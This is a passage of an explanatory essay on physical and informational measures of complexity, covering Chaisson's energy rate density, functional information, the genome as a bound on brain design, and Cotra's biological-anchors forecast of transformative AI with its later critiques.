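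The example of liquids mixing in a cup also fits poorly with Modis's equation. When two liquids mix by simple diffusion from a sharp boundary, the mixed layer widens with the square root of time. Entropy therefore grows fastest at the start, when the pattern is still simple, and its growth keeps slowing after that. If complexity were the rate of entropy growth, it would be highest at the start instead of rising to a peak and then falling.

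An even larger difficulty is that human society, unlike the cup of coffee, is not a closed system. The Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, which lets living things build and maintain order while entropy increases elsewhere. Modis himself calls the world described by his 28 milestones an open system. A cup with fresh cream running in and mixed coffee running out could keep its swirls for as long as the supply lasted. The Sun should last about another five billion years, so the closed-system argument gives no reason to expect a decline this century.

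The argument gives the wrong timescale when applied to the whole Universe, which may well be closed. Because his logistic curve is symmetric, Modis inferred in 2002 that the Universe would end in roughly another 15 billion years. But he also says the final state of maximum entropy follows the evaporation of black holes, which physicists expect to take around $10^{100}$ years for the largest ones. If entropy has that long to grow, there is no reason to place the midpoint of its growth in the lifetime of the Internet. For an open system, the supply of energy is a more natural quantity to measure, and the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson based a measure of complexity on it.

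## Energy flow and function as physical measures of complexity

Chaisson calls his measure energy rate density. It is the free energy that passes through each gram of a system every second, where free energy means energy that can still do work. Total energy would be a poor measure, because a star releases far more of it than a flower does, and Chaisson takes it for granted that the flower is more complicated. He therefore divides by mass:

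$$\Phi_m = \frac{\text{energy flowing through the system per second}}{\text{mass of the system}}$$

He usually gives the result in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 of these units.

The Sun gives off $4\times10^{33}$ ergs per second and has a mass of $2\times10^{33}$ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) calculates the figure for a human body from a daily diet of 2,700 kilocalories, which is an average of 130 watts. Dividing by 70 kg gives 1.9 watts per kilogram, or about 19,000 erg/s/g, nearly ten thousand times the Sun's energy rate density.

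The table combines these figures with the averages in Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*.

| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Animals | 40,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) puts galaxies and stars at roughly 0.01 to 100, plants and animals at 1,000 to 100,000, and society and machines above that. When he plots these values against the date each kind of system first appeared, they rise more and more steeply over 14 billion years. He takes this as evidence that complexity has increased throughout the history of the Universe, and at an accelerating rate.

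Chaisson prefers energy to information because scientists agree on what energy is and can measure it. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he calls information-based methods "overly abstract" and uses genomes to show how they fail. The human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA), while the lungfish genome has about 133 billion. An apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300. These examples are evidence against counting letters or genes, but such counts measure information only crudely, since much of a long genome may be repetitive. His stronger argument is that energy rate density is practical to measure. A power meter and a set of scales are enough to find it for a laptop, whereas no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

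### Awkward rankings

Free energy rate density may be easy to measure and still not be a good measure of complexity. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, objects that Chaisson never checks it against any other measure. When the ranking looks wrong, Chaisson tends to conclude that the high-scoring system must be more complex than people thought. For example, he gave the Pentium II chip a value of about $10^{11}$, far above the brain's 150,000, and concluded that the chip was more complex.

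Energy rate density also ranks living things in a strange order. Solis, a physician, collected these values from Chaisson's book: 10 million for the soil bacterium *Azotobacter*, a million for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and 900 for an average plant. A person riding a bicycle scores between 100,000 and 200,000, well below either bacterium. Birds score about 100,000, five times as much as humans, and jet aircraft score far above both. Modis, in a comment printed with Chaisson's chapter, called energy rate density the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but thought no one would accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal.

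Some of these results follow from the arithmetic. If each part's energy is counted once, the energy rate density of a whole is the mass-weighted average of its parts' values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The human body has a lower value than the brain, and the Milky Way has a lower value than the Sun. Solis notes that the galaxy would have ranked higher if Chaisson had compared it with a red dwarf, the most common kind of star, whose value is only 0.1.

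Human society seems to be an exception to this rule, since it scores 25 times as high as a human body. Chaisson presents this as a case of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. But he divides the world's energy use, about 2,600 watts per person, by the mass of the people alone, leaving out the cars, factories and power stations where fuel is burned. If each person's share of buildings, roads and machines weighs 50 tonnes, including it would lower society's score about a thousandfold, to roughly 500, less than a plant's. The choice of boundary matters for computers too, since a whole laptop scores 280,000, several hundred thousand times less than the bare Pentium chip.

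Wasted energy also raises the score. Chaisson defines his measure by free energy, but Solis points out that the published values use total energy, including energy lost as heat. A 60-watt incandescent bulb weighing 30 grams has an energy rate density of 20 million, close to that of a Boeing 747. A 9-watt LED bulb that gives the same light would score much lower, even though it contains electronics and the incandescent bulb is little more than a wire in a glass shell.

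Chaisson had answered some of these points in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (2011), long before Solis wrote. He argues that comparisons must be like with like. A horse uses about 8,000 erg/s/g at rest and 500,000 at full exertion, so comparing a resting animal with an active one is misleading. Published figures for birds often leave it unclear whether the bird was resting, and a hovering hummingbird can use eight times its resting rate. Part of the gap between birds and humans may therefore come from the measurements. He also suggests that birds may really be more complex than most animals, because they move in three dimensions and have elaborate lungs and wings. He has "no qualms" about ranking some machines above human bodies and brains, and stresses that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence.

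The demand to compare like with like is fair, but it weakens the case about birds more than the comparison between bacteria and plants. Chaisson explained the huge value for *Azotobacter* partly by the fact that it turns into a dormant spore when food runs out, but Solis replies that *E. coli* doesn't form spores and still scores a thousand times higher than plants. The appeal to flight also risks circularity, because flying clearly takes more energy than walking, but showing that it is more complex requires separate evidence. The same problem arises with human activities. Chaisson gives 50,000 for playing the violin and 200,000 for cycling, and says that balancing a moving bicycle is a complex task. Solis answers that nearly all the extra energy goes into the large leg muscles.

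Solis still suspects that energy rate density rises on average from stars to bacteria to animals, and asks for many more data points to test this. If so, it would be a rough guide to very large differences, such as the one between a star and a mouse, but not precise enough to compare a brain with a computer.

### What energy rate density implies about the future

Chaisson draws few conclusions about the future. He finds that the values for machines are rising faster than those for society, and says a technological singularity is near if the word means a major evolutionary milestone. He expects it to be no more fundamental than earlier milestones such as the origin of life. On whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them, he considers his data "not reliable enough to extrapolate". He also sees signs that growth is levelling off for engines and aircraft. Modis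 wanted Chaisson to extend the S-curves into the future, and read the same graphs as support for his own forecast of a slowdown.

The measure does yield rates of change. The power-to-weight ratio of American cars, which is their energy rate density in other units, rose from 3.7 horsepower per hundred pounds in 1978 to 5.5 in 2004, or about 1.5% a year. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold at which something important happens. A Daimler petrol engine of 1899, at 220,000, had already exceeded an obvious candidate, the human brain's 150,000. Among the computers Chaisson lists, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s was the first to pass the brain, at 320,000.

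The energy rate density of computers has hardly changed since then. Chaisson gives the iPhone 4, released in 2010, a value of about 300,000, and describes it as about 100 times faster and 20,000 times cheaper than a Cray supercomputer of decades earlier. A measure that changed so little while computers improved so much is a poor basis for forecasting what they will be able to do.

Chaisson's figures for society show a different difficulty. He estimates 20,000 erg/s/g for human ancestors 3 million years ago, 40,000 for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago and 300,000 for industrial societies 200 years ago. Each tenfold step towards the present roughly doubles the value, so for a society $T$ years ago

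$$\Phi_m \propto T^{-0.3}$$

Chaisson plots these values with both axes logarithmic and describes the straight line as exponential growth, but a straight line on such a graph represents a power law. Like the hyperbola through evenly spaced milestones, this curve becomes infinite at $T = 0$, which is the present, since he measures time backward from today. Here the energy estimates do show real acceleration, but the formula gives no value for any date after the present.

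Chaisson makes one dated forecast, about waste heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and the heat it radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Warming the surface by 3°C, from 288 to 291 kelvin, would take $(291/288)^4 - 1$, or about 4%, more heat, which is about 4,800 terawatts. People use about 19 terawatts, so eight doublings would be enough. If the use of non-renewable energy grows by 2% a year, each doubling takes 35 years and the whole rise takes about 280 years, even without any greenhouse gases. The date depends on total energy use and an assumed growth rate, not on energy rate density.

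### Functional information

A different approach is to ask how hard it is to find something that works. The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003 to measure this for molecules such as RNA, and the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues extended it to other systems in 2007. As *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) explains, one chooses a function and grades every possible configuration of the system by how well it performs that function. If $M$ of the $N$ possible configurations do at least as well as the one being measured, its functional information in bits is

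$$I = -\log_2 \frac{M}{N}$$

RNA is a chain of units of four kinds, so there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible chains of ten units. Suppose the function is sticking to a particular molecule, and 1,024 chains, including chain A, stick at least as well as A does. That is 1 in 1,024 of all the possible chains, so A has 10 bits of functional information. If chain B sticks better than all the others, only 1 chain in 1,048,576 does as well as B, so B has 20 bits. The worst chain has zero bits, because every chain does at least as well.

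Functional information avoids the main oddity of Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings. A random chain that does nothing useful has almost no functional information. But calculating it requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one works. A chain of 100 units has about $10^{60}$ possible forms, far too many to test. Experimenters can estimate functional information by sampling if working chains are common enough. If one random chain in a billion works, the functional information is about 30 bits. Nobody can list all the alternative configurations of a jet engine or a city.

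The result also depends on the chosen function. Chain B has 20 bits for sticking to one molecule and may have none for sticking to another. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), makes a related point about ranking whole systems. If one system can survive situations A, B and C and another can survive C, D and E, there is no absolute way to say which is functionally more complex. Only a system that can survive all five clearly ranks above both.

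### A proposed law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues propose a new law of nature, under which a system's functional information will increase over time if the system undergoes selection for one or more functions. They argue that the law covers any system with many interacting parts, a process that keeps producing new arrangements of them, and selection that makes some arrangements more likely to last.

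The theory therefore extends well beyond life. Stars begin as mostly hydrogen and helium, and stellar processes eventually produce more than a hundred elements. The oldest minerals in the cosmos are of about 20 kinds, while mineralogists have described more than 5,900 on Earth. Wong and colleagues name three sources of selection: static persistence (as in a stable crystal), dynamic persistence (as in an organism that keeps itself alive), and the generation of novelty.

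The evidence that selection increases genomic information is strongest for constant environments. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000) shows that in a fixed environment, natural selection forces a genome to store more information about its surroundings. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) reports the same tendency in digital organisms (programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete), but adds that past extinctions suggest information may not always have risen. In the RNA example, chain B can lose its 20 bits at once if a different molecule replaces the one it sticks to. A law about selection in general would have to cover changing environments too.

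The law's use of the word "function" is a problem for stars and minerals. If a mineral's only function is to persist, the law is close to the truism that lasting things last. The figures for minerals also count how many kinds exist, rather than measuring functional information. Testing the law on minerals would require fixing a function in advance, estimating $M/N$ at several dates and checking whether the fraction falls.

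Meredith Root-Bernstein (2024), *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, rejected the larger picture in a letter to the journal that had published the proposal. The proposers answered in Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, that simple things can remain widespread as complexity increases, and that this increase does not put humans at the centre. Bacteria, for instance, can remain the most numerous organisms while a few lineages grow more complex. That defence makes the law harder to use for forecasting, because the law no longer implies that any particular lineage will become more complex. Hazen and Wong expanded their case in the book *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). A review on the website Integral World found it exciting but in need of much more scrutiny.

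Even if the law is correct, it gives only the direction of change. Wong and colleagues compare it with the second law of thermodynamics, which also sets no speed, and they say that evolution can slow or stop when conditions limit new arrangements or selection. Functional information can also reach a maximum. In the RNA example, no chain of ten units can have more than 20 bits. Going from 10 bits to 20 might make a chain stick twice as well or a thousand times as well, and the law allows that step to take a population a week or a billion years.

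## The size of the genome as a bound on the complexity of the brain

Kurzweil also uses complexity to argue that working out how the human brain operates is a smaller task than it looks. He sees this work as a route to machines with human intelligence. The genome carries the inherited instructions for building a brain, and it contains fairly little information. If the brain's innate design contains no more information than that, Kurzweil reasons, engineers should be able to understand its basic principles by about 2030.

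DNA has four letters, so each letter can store two bits. The 3.2 billion letters of the human genome therefore store 6.4 billion bits, or 800 million bytes. Some writers round to 3 billion letters and get 750 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and one sequence, Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In 2010 Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression would shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes. *One Half an Argument*, his earlier reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, gives a figure of 23 million bytes of useful information, less than in Microsoft Word. Elsewhere he has given a range of 30 to 100 million bytes.

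All these figures look too low for lossless compression, which has to preserve every letter. The copies of Alu have mutated separately for millions of years, so a compressor must record how each one differs from the others. Programs designed for DNA usually shrink a human genome by only about a fifth. Kurzweil's numbers make more sense as guesses about how much of the genome matters.

His argument doesn't depend on them, because even the uncompressed genome is far smaller than a list of the brain's connections. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, uses figures of about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. A list that identified the neurons at both ends of every connection by 64-bit numbers would take $1.3\times10^{16}$ bits, about two million times the capacity of the genome. Kurzweil made a similar comparison in his reply to Lanier and concluded that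 the genome can't be a wiring diagram, so it must specify processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves.

### The dispute with Myers

Kurzweil presented the argument in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The biologist PZ Myers read a press summary and attacked the argument on his blog. His main objection was that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design, because the proteins it encodes produce a brain only through a long series of complicated interactions.

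Kurzweil replied that the press had misreported him. He said he had predicted success within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from DNA. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. The genome, he wrote, limits how much information the brain contains "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". He added that much of the brain's structure is repeated. The cerebellum has a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times, and the cortex has a more complicated module for recognising patterns that occurs about a billion times.

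In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers answered that the date had never been the issue. A small seed of information can start a process whose later steps add more, so in his view the size of the seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must contain very little information. Myers accepted that the cortex has similar repeated elements, but said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake". He argued that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them.

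He also complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists already understood, how much they still had to learn, or how fast they were learning it. A penny in a bank account grows exponentially, but it won't be worth a million dollars in twenty years. Without those measures, exponential growth can't be used to predict a date.

Two days later, the neurologist Steven Novella reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. Novella (2010) was closer to Myers's view but thought him too harsh. He thought Kurzweil had a fair point about forecasters who expect steady progress, since the project to read the human genome began slowly, sped up and finished early. But the last tenth of a genome is no harder to read than the first, whereas in speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, each gain in accuracy had been harder to get than the last. Novella expected brain research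 to be more like speech recognition.

Novella objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop, depth perception needs both eyes, the motor system needs practice against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Genes set the rules for connecting neurons, but the resulting pattern of connections depends on the input the brain receives.

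### What the genome does limit

A precise statement of the bound settles much of this. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it receives $y$ for free. Let $D$ be the brain's innate design and $|G|$ the length of the genome in bits. Let $M$ stand for the machinery of the fertilised egg together with the laws of physics and chemistry, and $E$ for the environment in which the brain develops. Then

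$$K(D \mid M, E) \le |G| + c$$

The proof is to construct a program that contains a copy of the genome, uses $M$ and $E$ to simulate development, and prints the resulting design. Its length is that of the genome plus $c$ bits for the simulator. $c$ is the same for every genome, so it isn't larger for animals with bigger brains.

Chance complicates the meaning of $D$. Identical twins have the same genome but different wiring, and De Domenico points out that random events in developing cells introduce variation that can't be predicted from the genome. A full record of one person's connections would have to include the outcomes of those events, and could be far longer than the genome. The innate design must therefore be whatever identical twins have in common, which is a probability distribution that makes some brains likely and others unlikely, like the "theory" in the definition of effective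 complexity. The inequality limits how long a description of this distribution needs to be.

The bound holds even though proteins interact in complicated ways, because those interactions follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of chemistry, just as the second million digits of pi follow from a short program. A long calculation can produce a surprising result, but the result's Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the length of the program that produced it. Any new information has to come from outside the process or from chance. Myers was therefore wrong that a seed never limits the result, at least for a process that runs by itself.

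His processor example is correct about learning. You can't infer the size of Microsoft Word from a processor's transistor count, because people wrote Word separately and loaded it later. Similarly, the genome doesn't limit what an adult has learned. If the senses deliver even a million bits per second, they match the information in the genome in less than two hours. But Kurzweil had explicitly set learning aside, so the example doesn't refute his claim.

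Novella's objection is more serious because it concerns the design itself. If the visual cortex takes shape only in response to light, then part of its design comes from $E$. The inequality allows for this by treating $E$ as given, but engineers have to supply a suitable environment or work out what the environment contributed and build that in. Light and gravity are easy to supply, but years with people who already speak a language are harder. Including those people in $E$ also makes the bound nearly uninformative, because a very short program could get the design by copying it from one of their brains. The egg raises a similar difficulty, since nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a working cell to someone who didn't have one.

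The genome is too small to list the connections between the cortex's billion repeated modules individually. Picking out one module among a billion takes about 30 bits, so naming just one connection for each module would take 30 billion bits, about five times the whole genome. The connections must therefore come mostly from general rules, chance and experience. The same limit applies to the later claim by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that evolution refined each brain circuit individually. Myers and Novella may still be right that the differences between modules are essential, because a billion identical modules might be useless until experience had made them different.

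### Short descriptions that are hard to use

Biologists have had the human genome since the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, and it is small enough to fit easily on a phone. But nobody can work out the brain's operating principles from it, and Kurzweil agrees.

One reason is that compression makes a description harder to understand. The shortest program for an object has to look random, because any pattern left in it would allow a shorter program. Engineers want parts they can name, test and change separately, which usually makes a description longer. Natural selection doesn't favor such parts, so a gene can affect the brain, the heart and the skin at once, and a change in one gene may matter only in the presence of another.

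The genome is also short because chemistry folds the proteins and moves them around without instructions for calculating their paths. A computer simulating an embryo would have to calculate the folding and movement, and simulating every molecule is far beyond any computer. The brain may therefore be logically deep in Bennett's sense, with a short description that takes an enormous time to run.

The search that produced the human genome was also long. There are $2^{6{,}400{,}000{,}000}$ possible genomes of human length, and natural selection adds information to genomes slowly. Evolution took about 600 million years to get from the first animals with neurons to humans. Engineers would also have to search for a different compact recipe that could build a mind on a computer without cells.

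Kurzweil's actual plan avoids most of these problems, because it starts from the brain rather than the genome. In his reply to Lanier, he expected researchers to study hundreds of brain regions, each with its own methods, and to replace groups of neurons with simpler programs that do the same job. He mentions work by Lloyd Watts and Carver Mead in which this greatly reduced the computing needed. How long the plan takes depends on how well researchers can observe and test living brains, so the expected date is the same whether the genome holds 50 million bytes or 800 million.

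### Networks that a smaller network generates

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals inherit brain structure that makes them quick learners, and that AI researchers should build similar structure into their systems. Zador and others use the term "genomic bottleneck" for the gap between how much information the genome can hold and how much it would take to specify the brain's wiring. The genome is too small to pass on every detail of a successful brain, so evolution has to find compact rules that work.

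The bottleneck applies only to large brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to a review of this work, *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024). Identifying the two neurons that a connection joins takes 18 bits, so a list of all the connections would take about 16,000 bytes. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes, which is more than a thousand times the size of that list.

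Researchers study the bottleneck with pairs of artificial neural networks. A small network, the "g-net", represents the genome. It calculates how strong the connection should be between each pair of neurons in a larger network, the "p-net". The p-net then performs a task, and training adjusts the g-net according to the p-net's mistakes. Shuvaev and colleagues published a version of this method in 2024. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two tests of short-term memory.

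In the harder test, the network receives a stream of zeros and ones and must output whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. A single network must do this for every $n$ from 2 up to a maximum. Hamidi and colleagues began with one module of 20 to 80 neurons and trained it on $n = 2$. Once it was more than 98% accurate, they added a copy to handle $n = 3$, and so on up to $n = 40$. The wiring inside each copy stayed fixed, but the connections from each module to the next had to be learned. The researchers trained these connections directly in some networks and used a g-net to generate them in others.

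Both methods worked up to $n = 40$. With 80 neurons per module, there are 6,400 possible connections from each module to the next, so 39 modules have about 243,000 connections between them. The g-net, as Hamidi and colleagues describe it, has about 3,000 adjustable numbers, so the compression ratio is about 80 to 1. With 20 neurons per module, the ratio is only about 8 to 1, because the p-net shrinks much faster than the g-net. These counts exclude each module's output connections, which both methods trained in the ordinary way.

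The generated connections were also similar from one pair of modules to the next, whereas the directly trained ones had nothing in common. When Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections, the generated networks kept more of their accuracy than the directly trained ones if the modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

This supports part of Kurzweil's case. The same task could be solved with 243,000 unrelated weights or with weights generated from 3,000 numbers, so a list of connections can greatly overstate how much information a task needs. But the task suits compression unusually well, since checking 40 digits is much like checking 39. The human genome would need a compression ratio of about two million to one, on tasks that are much less alike. A small g-net also doesn't reduce the amount of computation 80-fold, because at each step of training it still has to generate every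 connection, and the full p-net still has to run.

### From the genome to a date

Ajeya Cotra calculated a date from the size of the genome, which Kurzweil never did. Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She asked when someone would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computing required in six ways, each based on a quantity from biology, and weighted each estimate. She measured computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications.

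| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing by one brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Computing by all animal brains in evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
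| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The genome anchor treats evolution as a search. Evolution tried out compact genomes that code for large brains and never searched through all possible brains directly. Perhaps researchers could do the same, in which case they would need to train only about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the genome has bytes. Cotra took the genome to be 750 million bytes and calculated the training requirement as

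$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times n(P)$$

$F$ is the computation the model does in the time a human would take to process one second of experience, which she put at $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $n(P)$ is the number of training episodes, which grows roughly as $P^{0.8}$. $H$ is the length of an episode, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model. In evolution this takes about a generation, so she let $H$ range from 1 to 32 years, with a typical value of about 5 years, or $1.7\times10^8$ seconds. Her median of $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP then implies about two billion episodes, or between two and three per parameter.

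The brain-sized network for long tasks rests on similar assumptions but has about $3\times10^{14}$ parameters. It needs 30,000 times as much computing as the genome anchor, mainly because the genome anchor has so few parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the genome anchor.

Converting a computing requirement into a date takes three more assumptions, which the research organisation Epoch AI summarised in 2022. The first is that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. The second is that after 2025 the largest training budget doubles every two years, up to 1% of the biggest country's GDP. The third is that better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years (three for the genome anchor). *Biological Anchors*, a walkthrough by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), adds the starting points: a dollar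 bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020, and the budget would reach a billion dollars in 2025. The table applies these inputs to the genome anchor's median.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | $10^{17}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ | $4\times10^{19}$ |
| Largest budget | $1 million | $1 billion | $360 billion |
| Affordable FLOP | $10^{23}$ | $4\times10^{26}$ | $1.6\times10^{31}$ |
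| Required FLOP | $3\times10^{33}$ | $10^{33}$ | $1.9\times10^{31}$ |

The last two rows meet in about 2042. All six anchors together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Kurzweil used the size of the genome only as an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's design. Here it is an estimate of how much a machine has to learn, so an overestimate matters as much as an underestimate. Alexander objected that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as the human one, and that most human DNA has to do with organs other than the brain, such as the kidneys. He also pointed out that each candidate genome would have to grow into a brain before anyone could test it. Researchers probably don't have time for that, as evolution did.

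Cotra herself had strong doubts. A model with 750 million parameters that performs $10^{16}$ operations a second would use each parameter about 13 million times a second, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter per input. Researchers could probably design such a model only if they found out how the genome codes for a brain or invented something equally efficient. If that were easy, she argued, they would already be doing it to save money. She also doubted that ordinary training methods could search through such compact designs. In the g-net experiments, these methods did so on a very small scale, with a compression ratio of 80 to 1.

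She found another interpretation more plausible, in which researchers would train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome would indicate how many long episodes they had to add. She tested this idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human one. Training a mouse-sized model on 750 million episodes of an hour each would have cost only about two million dollars in 2020. Since nobody had built a model that could learn a new video game in a few minutes, she counted this as evidence against the genome anchor and gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

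The genome may correspond to the program that sets up an AI system's network and specifies how it learns, with the connections between neurons corresponding to the network's parameters. People write the program, which takes only a few hundred lines of code for a simple language model. Training produces the parameters, which can number in the billions. If this comparison is right, the genome's size is some guide to how much code researchers have to write, but little guide to how much computing the training will need.

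### Why the forecast was too late

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which compares Cotra's report to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that a brain and a computer program use computing so differently that one can't be used to estimate what the other needs. He expected researchers to find a new method before they could afford the brute-force approach, and Cotra's estimates of parameters and episodes might not apply to the new method. He also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was about thirty years away, because forecasters have been placing human-level AI thirty years in the future for decades.

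Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. He said it describes one very expensive way to build transformative AI, and someone may well find a cheaper way before anyone can afford that one, so the date is a soft upper bound. He answered the point about the thirty-year pattern by saying that "a few decades" had been a reasonable forecast for some time, and that Moravec had done well compared with people who saw no prospect of human-level AI.

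This makes the report's logic much like that of the genome argument, in which a known way of doing something sets an upper bound on how hard it can be. Cotra knew of reasons her dates might be too late and reasons they might be too early, and she settled on treating the median as a central estimate. But if a forecaster uses an upper bound as a central estimate, the event is likely to come sooner than the forecast.

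The median year, 2052, is still far off, but Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers it no longer plausible, and most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander's explanation relies on a comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs of a 2023 update of the model against what happened between 2020 and 2025. Crox found that effective compute, the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold forecast.

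Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. The report forecast that they would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient, which explains about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. A smaller part of the gap arose because the report didn't account for companies running training for longer. The forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close.

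The estimate for algorithms came mainly from a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The report used a slower halving time of two or three years, on the grounds that progress on a transformative model would be harder than progress on a simple benchmark. Later research found instead that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that she had studied this input least.

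Yudkowsky was right that human-level AI would probably come well before the 2050s, but wrong about how it would arrive. He suspected that just making systems like GPT-3 bigger would soon stop improving them. Alexander finds that no new method had replaced them by 2026, and that progress came from much more computing and from better versions of the same kind of system. When Crox put the measured growth rates into the updated model, the model's forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

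The genome figure hardly distorted the overall median, because its estimate was near the middle of the range and had only a tenth of the weight. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the model produces almost the same result with only the brain-sized network for medium tasks. In his earlier walkthrough, he dropped the genome anchor, changed the other weights and made several economic assumptions less optimistic, all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

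The growth rate of effective compute affects the projected date far more than the number of bytes does. The largest training runs of 2020 used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the genome anchor requires $3\times10^{33}$, which is 30 billion times as much. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 19 years, but at the actual rate of 10.7-fold it takes about 10. Replacing the 750 million bytes with Kurzweil's 50 million would reduce the requirement about ninefold, which at the actual rate would bring the date forward by less than a year.

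## How fast natural selection can add information

The size of the genome limits how complex a brain's innate design can be, but the speed of natural selection may set a much tighter limit on how far the human design differs from a chimpanzee's. Selection adds useful information to a gene pool slowly, and the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, so the genetic changes behind human intelligence should have a short description. Some writers conclude that a small change to a machine's design could also make it far more intelligent.

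Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives a simple version of the limit. Suppose each couple has 16 children and two of them survive to breed, so the population stays the same size. One child in eight survives. The carriers of a genetic variant can therefore multiply at most eightfold in a generation, and only if all their children survive. A variant that an eighth of the population carries could spread to everyone in one generation. Picking one possibility out of eight takes

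$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

so selection supplies at most three bits per generation. A variant that starts with one person in 64 needs at least two generations, and its spread is worth six bits.

Weaker selection takes longer to spread a variant to the whole population, but the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that it requires the same number of deaths. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number equals the information gained.

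### Worden's five kilobytes

In 1995, Robert Worden published a more general limit in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. He wanted to count only the genetic information that affects bodies and behaviour, so he defined "genetic information in the phenotype", the phenotype being an organism's observable traits. It is a property of a population rather than an individual, and it rises as the members become more alike. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022), a postscript to the original paper, gives two examples. The measure rises by one bit if a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the typical spread of body weights narrows from 10 kg either side of the average to 5 kg.

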